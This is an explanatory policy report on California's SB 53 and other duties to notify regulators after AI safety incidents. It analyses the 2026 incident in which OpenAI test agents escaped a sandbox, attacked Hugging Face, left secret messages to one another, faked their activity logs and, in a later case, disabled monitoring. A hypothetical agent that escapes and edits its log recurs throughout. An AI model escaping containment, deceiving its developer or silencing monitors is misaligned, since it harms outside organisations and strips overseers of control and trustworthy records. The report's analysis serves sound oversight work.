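# Mandatory Notification of Regulators After AI Safety Incidents

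## What an automatic duty to notify is, and what it leaves to management

A notification duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a defined event within a set time. Banks, airlines and companies that hold personal data already have such duties. In September 2025, California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which imposed one on developers of the most capable AI models. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that borrow California's definition of the reportable event, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a notification duty. Elsewhere such rules are scarce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that excludes the United States and China, counted 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious-incident reporting, against 78 confirmed absences.

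Developers learn of their own failures before regulators do. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that compulsory reports help to close this gap in knowledge because companies may be reluctant to disclose serious events. Under a duty to notify, management no longer decides whether to tell the authority about a qualifying event. The company still makes other decisions, which are easiest to see by following a single event from start to finish.

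### From an alert to the regulator's desk

A hypothetical California company is training a large model and testing it as an agent, a program that pursues a goal by running code and using tools with little supervision. The company has confined the agent to a closed network. On the night of 1 March, the agent gets out, probes another firm's server, and edits its own activity log to hide the connections.

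Nobody is watching at that hour, so detection depends on software. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes how AI providers monitor deployed systems in layers. Fast filters screen the model's inputs and outputs, slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the fast tools miss. Suppose the company uses similar tools on its tests, and one of them raises an alert before morning. An engineer still has to decide whether it is a false alarm and how severe the problem is, a step known as triage. On 4 March the engineer confirms that the agent left the network, and the security team stops the test and copies the logs.

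The company's lawyers then compare the facts with the legal definition of a reportable event. They argue for two weeks and conclude on 20 March that the event qualifies. Someone fills in a form on a state web portal. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) accepts confidential reports there from both developers and members of the public, according to the portal's page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. An official reads the report and may forward it to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

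SB 53 places the duty to report on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so, of at most $1 million per violation.

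### The five parts of the duty

The trigger is the legally defined event that brings the duty into force. A harm-based trigger requires injury, death or damage that has already occurred. A warning-based trigger requires only evidence that danger has increased. SB 53 contains both kinds. Its reportable event, a "critical safety incident", has four categories, three of which depend on harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody was harmed on 1 March, so the hypothetical company has to report only if the altered log and the escape fit that fourth category. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU definition rests mainly on harm that has happened and leaves out near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

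A duty to notify can have no effect for years if the incidents that trigger it are vaguely defined. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) wrote in its comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI.

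A notification rule sets how long a company has to report and when that period begins. California allows 15 days from the developer's discovery of the incident, or 24 hours if the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU's general data protection law allows 72 hours for a breach of personal data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), a study of incident data, recommends a sliding scale from 24 hours for the most severe AI incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Faster reports contain less detail, since a company that reports within a day will know little about the cause. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let a company send a bare notice first if preparing a fuller account would interfere with containing the damage, and send the rest once the event is over.

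The recipient matters because agencies differ in what they can understand and what they can order. In California, the ordinary report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority suits the danger, which may be the police. Arnold and Llerena argue that a report to an office with little authority brings most of the burden of reporting and little of the benefit.

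The required report ranges from a few lines to the findings of a full investigation. California's form has four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires much more. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must describe the chain of events, the model's part in it, the root cause and the corrective action, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

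The last part of the duty is what the recipient must do, and legislators can most easily leave this part underspecified. The Office of Emergency Services has to review each developer's report and, from 2027, publish an anonymized annual summary. The law does not oblige it to reply, investigate or order a repair. It is easier to check that a duty exists in law than to find out whether anybody acts on the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses governments against a checklist that, for this reason, has separate items for whether a reporting channel exists, whether reporting is legally required, and whether published official records show that an authority has received or handled specific incidents.

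### Voluntary disclosure, internal escalation and automatic stops

A company that discloses an incident voluntarily chooses when to do so, to whom and in how much detail. OpenAI did this in July 2026, when it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Arnold and Llerena doubt that any state law required the disclosure. They also think a voluntary system has a perverse result, because companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. A duty on every developer removes that disadvantage, provided that the others comply.

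Internal escalation passes information up the company but not outside it. SB 53 also requires this, through a separate mechanism. A large frontier developer must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, send the employee who used it a monthly update, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses a particular director, that director does not see the report. None of this information reaches the state unless an employee goes to the authorities directly, which the law also protects.

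A duty to notify also lets the developer keep working. An automatic pause would oblige it to halt a training run or withdraw a model until it had met some condition. SB 53 attaches no such consequence to a report. The hypothetical company could file its form in the morning and restart the same test in the afternoon, unless its own published safety framework ruled that out. In its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an amendment under which developers would disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but the enacted text omits that disclosure. According to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI vuole maggiori controlli sui modelli AI*, OpenAI itself chose to suspend training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in.

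Some rules appear to let a government body stop a release but do not. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on would require developers to submit models to a federal evaluator before release. The evaluator could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

### Where judgment returns

A company can report only the incidents it notices, so it must first decide how hard to look for them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, but each developer writes its own. Automated monitoring will not find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running commercial services, and the figure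 excludes any that nobody noticed, so it gives only a rough idea of how much an AI developer's monitoring would miss.

Arnold and Llerena warn that a company also has a reason to do a risk assessment badly or skip it if the assessment triggers a reporting obligation and the law sets no minimum standard for it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* proposes a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that companies can't safely remain ignorant of them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked for a similar rule, which would require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security.

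Once the company has noticed an event, it has to classify it. It may have to decide whether the agent edited its log to deceive the developer or deleted files as a side effect of some other step, or whether one escape from one test network demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two honest lawyers could reach different answers, and the one who decides the event doesn't qualify spares the client a report. Arnold and Llerena see this as circular, because the company must know how dangerous the event was before it owes a report, but the report is meant to help people find that out. How to count incidents is also uncertain, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many.

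The Institute for Law & AI would narrow this discretion by requiring developers to report certain observable events whether or not harm results, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or an autonomous cyberattack. Under that rule, the hypothetical company would have had little to argue about after 4 March. A fixed list will miss kinds of failure that nobody has yet seen, but the institute would also require developers to report anything they consider material to public safety. This second requirement depends on the developer's judgment, but it can only add to the reports that the list already requires.

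The deadline can also be disputed, because SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident but does not define discovery. The hypothetical report was due on 16 March if the alert counts as discovery, or on 19 March if the engineer's confirmation does. If discovery means the lawyers' conclusion that the event qualified, the company has until 4 April, but the two earlier deadlines had passed by the time the lawyers finished. Good records can settle part of such a dispute. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, which would help to establish when an organisation detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage, though someone would still have to judge whether the incident was reportable.

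### How a notice might change conduct

California's legislators justified the duty mainly as a source of information. They wrote in SB 53's findings that prompt reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. A duty could serve these purposes without changing how developers behave.

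A duty to notify could change developers' behaviour in five ways. Fear of punishment can influence managers before any incident, if they expect a failure they must report to lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A regulator that has read the notice can intervene by asking questions, ordering repairs or restricting use. Other developers can learn of the weakness and correct it in their own systems. Publicity can provoke reactions from customers, investors and journalists, which a company may fear more than the regulator's. And senior managers may start to pay attention to a failure simply because their company has to report it officially.

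Each route needs more than the notice. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report, but a properly reported incident carries no penalty under the act unless it also exposes another violation, such as a breach of the company's own safety framework. The act exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public gets only the annual summary. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the act also does not let officials pass reports to other developers exposed to the same failure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before the bill became law, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) expected existing regulators to deal with many of the risks that reports uncover, and advised the state to look for gaps in those regulators' authority. Full supervision combines notice with investigation, powers to intervene, publicity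 and penalties.

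## California's SB 53: the event, the deadline and the recipient

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. When something goes wrong, a developer has to work out whether the event is a critical safety incident, how soon it must report and to whom. Most mishaps will not qualify, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and depends partly on the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic risk

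The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk by both size and cause. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

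- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as a loss of property.

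Some large dangers fall outside these limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they occurred at different times and through separate channels. A cyberattack that a model carries out on its own can count, but the institute reads the definition as excluding an attack of any scale that a person directs the model to carry out.

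### The four categories

The Legislature then listed four kinds of critical safety incident. The first involves model weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model responds.

| Category | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft or tampering | Someone accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury |
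| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control | The model is out of control, in a sense the act leaves undefined | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, under further conditions | None |

Weight theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, however slightly. Property damage alone can require a report only under the catastrophic harm category, where the $1 billion threshold applies, and the wording of that category is ambiguous. If a model attacked a power grid on its own in a way that could have done $2 billion in damage, and engineers stopped it after $30 million, a lawyer could argue that the catastrophic risk never materialised, or that it did but caused less damage than it could have. The first reading seems more natural, and under it no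 report would be required.

The deception category is the only warning-based trigger in the definition, and it applies only when five conditions are all met. The model must use deceptive techniques, so open disobedience is not enough. It must use them against the frontier developer, which excludes a model that deceives a customer or another company. The deception must serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. It must also occur in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

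Developers run tests that tempt models to deceive, and without the exception for evaluations, each resulting deception could require a report. A test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception of the developer, so a model that hid its actions during one would probably still fall within the category. The last condition is harder to meet, because the developer has to connect what may be a small act of concealment with a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

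According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the definition in response to the bill's opponents by limiting certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm. The act's whistleblower chapter still has a wider version of the weight-theft category, in which damage to or loss of property is enough. That version helps to identify which employees the chapter protects but does not expand what the company must report.

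### A theft without injury and an injury without a clear cause

If a developer discovers that thieves have copied a frontier model's weights from its servers, but nobody has been hurt, it does not have to report the incident to Cal OES, even though the thieves can now run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weight-theft and loss-of-control categories both require death or bodily injury. The catastrophic-harm category does not apply, even if the weights are worth more than $1 billion, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers things a model does, and here people stole the weights. The deception category applies only when the model itself does the deceiving.

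The duty to report might arise later. If the thieves used the model in an attack that injured someone, the theft would arguably have resulted in bodily injury, and the 15-day period would start when the developer discovered this. A warning would have been most useful before then, and the developer might never connect the attack with its model.

An employee could report a danger sooner. The act protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger and they tell the attorney general about it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the company has no duty to report such a danger to Cal OES.

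Suppose a hospital uses a frontier model to steer a supply robot, which misjudges a corner and breaks a nurse's wrist. Because this is a bodily injury, the developer's duty to report depends on whether anyone lost control of the model. The category probably applies if the robot kept moving after staff pressed the stop button, but if it stopped when told to, the developer's lawyers could call the accident an ordinary malfunction.

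An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives some help with the undefined term. It describes loss-of-control scenarios as ones in which models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer", and lists them separately from reliability problems such as false output. By that description, a robot moving about unattended might qualify even if its only error was to misjudge a corner. A court could consult the analysis but would not have to adopt it. The broken wrist is therefore more likely to be reported than the theft, even though the theft could matter far more to public safety.

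### The clock and the recipient

Under SB 53, a single incident can require both a report to Cal OES within 15 days and, if it poses an imminent danger, a warning within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the warning goes to law enforcement because the police can respond faster than Cal OES, and that the 15-day report is still due afterwards. The act lets the developer choose which authority to warn, so developers would benefit from knowing in advance whom to call about a suspected pathogen or an attack on a water system.

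The committee's example of an event that calls for the urgent notice is a developer detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. The enacted 24-hour duty covers only critical safety incidents, though, and a weapon that has not yet hurt anyone is hard to place in any of the four categories. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law similarly when it considers which failures to report an employee could expose. It concludes that some harm must usually have happened already, with more on the way, and that deception is the only exception. A developer that found the weapon could still call the police.

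In a letter that the committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations argued that the 15-day limit was too rigid because a company may not know all the facts by then. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, but the Legislature did not grant that period. Their objection to the deadline is fairly weak, because a developer can complete the form's four short items before it understands the incident's cause.

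The form's brevity makes the report less useful, because developers do not have to give the model's name, the number of people hurt, the cause or the steps they have taken. Cal OES could probably ask for these details, since the act lists what the reporting mechanism must include and does not forbid more. Amending a report is optional, so a mistaken first account may remain the only one on file. The act prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

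### What happens to the report

Cal OES must review every developer's report but need not review those from the public. Cal OES and the attorney general must each "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security before forwarding an incident report to another part of government.

Cal OES has no duty to investigate or act. The Institute for Law & AI finds that it also lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The most effective thing Cal OES can do may be to forward a report to an agency with stronger powers, which the act allows but does not require. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California Report, told CalMatters that the law's practical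 impact would depend heavily on enforcement and on the resources agencies receive.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public records requests on the ground that disclosure might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office's annual report to the Legislature and the governor will contain only anonymized, aggregated information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

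Anonymity is difficult when the law covers few companies. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. The number may have grown since. If it is still small, readers could guess which company a detailed entry describes, so officials have a reason to keep the entries vague.

The first annual report had not appeared by August 2026. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gave the report's due date as 1 January 2027 and listed no filed report. The act requires no earlier count, and the register does not show how many incidents, if any, developers reported in the law's first months.

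### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Cal OES also receives information that does not depend on an incident. A large frontier developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, such as using an unreleased model to write the company's own software. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this reporting important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release, and SB 53's public transparency reports cover only released models.

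An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal assessments public. Legislators replaced this with confidential summaries. The business groups still opposed the summaries. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and feared that criminals or foreign adversaries would try to steal the files. In response, the act limits access to staff with a specific need to know.

A quarterly summary could alert the state to a danger that no incident report would mention, such as a model's growing ability to escape its test environment. But the duty applies to "any assessment", so its value depends on which assessments a developer makes under the safety framework it wrote. The information may also be almost three months old when the state receives it.

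### Penalties and the federal alternative

Only the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for SB 53's civil penalty, which can apply to unreported incidents and false statements. The amount depends on the severity of the violation. The maximum is $1 million, down from the $10 million legislators had earlier set, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. One unreported incident would therefore cost the smallest company that qualifies as large at most 0.2% of its annual revenue.

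SB 53 leaves other laws in force, and the attorney general can use them without waiting for a report. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, alleging public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

The act also lets developers comply through federal rules. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated standard satisfies SB 53's incident-reporting duty by meeting that standard. Failing to meet it violates SB 53. Cal OES must withdraw the designation if the federal standard becomes too weak.

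This arrangement would save companies from filing twice. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so a developer might comply fully with SB 53 while Cal OES receives no notice of its incidents.

### What the California Report had recommended

Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. In its chapter on reporting, Bommasani and colleagues advised starting with a narrow set of tightly defined harms, because schemes in other fields had sometimes used criteria so broad that important reports risked getting lost among trivial ones. SB 53's short list of harms follows this advice.

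They did not intend the list to stay fixed, however. They wanted agencies to review incoming reports often, look for unanticipated risks and reconsider the criteria. Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that legislators consider letting agencies expand the criteria themselves. SB 53 starts with a narrow definition and has no such mechanism for correcting it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not of "critical safety incident." The act does not allow Cal OES to change that definition either.

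SB 53 follows the report more closely on who may file. Bommasani and colleagues favoured compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, and the law provides for both. It also encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues also considered it crucial to share reports with agencies that have relevant expertise and authority. SB 53 permits this sharing but does not require it. They cautioned that reviewing and investigating reports takes staff and money. The act appropriates no money for that work, though the state could fund it through the ordinary budget.

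They also worried about underreporting. They cited evidence that compliance is low even where reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines, and thought safe harbours or other incentives could help. A safe harbour protects a reporting company from some of the legal consequences of what it discloses. SB 53 offers confidentiality but no such protection, so a developer that files a candid report may give the attorney general evidence for a case under another law.

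### The changes proposed in November 2026

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety law. He wanted the reportable events to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting proposals, which would shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and expand incident reporting. They would also let officials order a model's emergency shutdown.

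A 48-hour limit alone would not require anyone to report the stolen weights, because the theft would still fall outside the definition. A wider definition could bring such events to the state's attention, but Cal OES would need more powers to deal with them. The proposals partly address this. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying a report by Anadolu Agency, states that the office would have to investigate after each shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. An incident report that did not lead to a shutdown order would not trigger this obligation. The recommendations are not binding until the Legislature acts, and its members could introduce bills from 7 December.

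## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and why California's duty did not apply

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. In August a state official told legislators that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold. Evidence that came out later that month weakens his conclusion, although the law's wording still partly supports it.

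### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an article by San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, escaped and attacked Hugging Face's servers from 11 to 13 July 2026, the dates given in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

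Nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox or to attack another company. OpenAI said they attacked Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might store the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed meant more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that summarised METR's findings.

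Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it with more than 17,000 automated actions, but it did not yet know whose agent it was. On 20 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, and it announced this the next day. Hugging Face later found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

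In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have made OpenAI discover this sooner. Weak monitoring may be common in the industry. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

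If SB 53 had applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report would have been due on 4 August. The deadline could also have been earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. An earlier escape could have been a separate incident with its own deadline if it met the definition.

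According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which authorities or what the company had told them.

### Whether the attack met the definition

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the three harm-based categories of critical safety incident did not apply. The fourth and last category covers a model that deceives its developer. In July, days after OpenAI's announcement, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI examined the conditions for this category and found each open to dispute.

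Arnold and Llerena first considered whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the company's test with stolen information, which could count as deception. But the agents might have used every available means of solving the task without hiding anything, and Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions.

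METR published its report on 26 August. It found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A false log is much better evidence of deception than an escape, because an agent can break out of a sandbox openly. The law also requires that the developer be the one deceived, and it probably was, because the logs were OpenAI's records of its own test.

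The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The false log entries meet this condition if they were meant to hide the agents' activity from OpenAI's security staff. If they were meant only to win a better score, OpenAI's lawyers could describe them as cheating on an exam. The two purposes can overlap, since a model that breaks the rules to reach an answer has a reason to hide that from anyone checking its work.

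The law's exception for evaluations caused the sharpest disagreement. KQED wrote that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. That account leaves out deception, the only one of the law's four incident categories that contains the exception. The exception covers only deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

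Arnold and Llerena argue that OpenAI's test was not designed to elicit deception. They infer from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved, that the test was meant to measure hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, and as far as they know nobody planned an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the safety filters off is designed to make models defeat security controls, and that the agents merely defeated the wrong ones. That reply might excuse the escape, but it is much weaker for the false logs. A test of hacking skill does not involve asking a model to mislead the people running it, so Arnold and Llerena have the better reading of the text.

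The exception fits more easily with an earlier test at Anthropic, which KQED also describes. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. Any deception the model used to do so would have been part of an evaluation designed to elicit an escape. Mythos then went further and built a multi-step route to the wider internet, and lawyers could argue about whether the exception covers that.

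The remaining condition is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet. Greater hacking skill makes an agent's mistakes more dangerous, but they pointed out that most improvements in AI do too. They also thought an attack that injured nobody and cost little money was far from a catastrophe on the scale the law describes.

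There is also an argument that the duty did apply. The law's definition of catastrophic risk lists two kinds of conduct that occurred in July: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and the evasion of a developer's control. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Having said this, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the attack demonstrated no material increase in risk. It could still argue that the increase concerned ordinary cybercrime and fell well short of catastrophe.

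By the end of August, the evidence for deception was fairly good and the evaluation exception looked unlikely to apply. The last condition remained uncertain, and an incident must meet every condition to fit the definition.

### The state's view

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on the attack that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow is deputy director of the homeland security division at Cal OES, the office that receives incident reports. It is not clear from the quotation which condition he thought was missing.

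His statement is not a court ruling, and the attorney general could still sue if he disagreed. But a developer accused of failing to report could point out that the office that receives the reports had agreed with it.

Snow testified 16 days before METR published its evidence about the logs. But the deadline runs from the developer's own discovery, so OpenAI's duty depends on when its staff found the false entries. If they found them in late July, the company had reason to examine the deception category well before Snow testified.

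Two weeks after METR's report, state officials had given no visible sign of reconsidering. On 9 September Mission Local quoted a Cal OES spokesperson as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A spokesperson for Governor Newsom added that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Neither quoted remark mentions the falsified logs.

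The Cal OES defence is sound in general. The state would learn little about AI from a report that a criminal had stolen an employee's password at an AI company. But in July, an AI company's own models escaped from a test and attacked an outsider. A legislature could require companies to report incidents like that without requiring them to report every stolen password.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies had no qualifying incidents, properly reported the ones they had, or failed to report them.

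Another case, in October, came closer to the law's wording. OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An agent that silences an alert hides its conduct from its developer. If these agents were doing the company's ordinary work, the evaluation exception would not apply, and the remaining dispute would be about catastrophic risk.

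### Other companies and other delays

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of the Hugging Face news, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 4 September Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local, which relays the Reuters report, writes that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents.

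| Incident | When the agents acted | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| German website | May | 4 September | Reuters |

The public learned fastest about the attack that the victim announced. In the other two cases, it took three months or more. A developer may itself discover a breach late, perhaps while searching old logs after another company's announcement, so these delays do not prove that either company withheld what it knew. SB 53's reporting period would have started only when the developer discovered the breach. But the time before discovery is just as dangerous for people whose systems an agent has entered.

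The order of events suggests that one disclosure prompted others. When KQED published its article in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had publicly admitted to containment failures. KQED cautioned that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI might have had failures they had not disclosed, and Meta soon admitted to one. In November an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that "every major AI lab" had identified the same problem. That remark supports the suspicion that there have been more incidents than the public knows about, but OpenAI had an interest in making it, because the state had just sued the company and it was complaining of being singled out.

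Bonta lists further targets of OpenAI's agents in his complaint, including databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. He also alleges that swarms of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has tested these allegations.

### What voluntary disclosure supplied and withheld

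OpenAI told the public a good deal about the Hugging Face attack. In its announcement of 21 July, it named one of the models, admitted that an unreleased model had taken part and said that the safety filters were off. On 26 August it published a technical report, and it gave METR and Redwood Research access to some of its records. The first announcement contained roughly as much information as California's four-item form requires, so the state might have learned very little from a compulsory report on this incident.

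Arnold and Llerena list what officials would have needed to know but could not find out in July. The list includes how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives OpenAI had given the agents, and how long the company took to detect the breach and then to contain it. It also includes whether similar incidents had happened earlier, when OpenAI alerted the affected parties, and what safeguards it would adopt before restarting the test. Some of the answers directly affect whether an event is reportable. For example, the effort needed to regain control helps show whether the developer had lost it.

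The independent inquiry answered only some of these questions because OpenAI limited its scope. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though the company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it did not discuss OpenAI's organisational failures.

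As a result, the public learned much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's. METR could report that agents had faked their logs, but not whether managers had seen warnings in May and carried on, which a regulator would most want to know when deciding whether to intervene.

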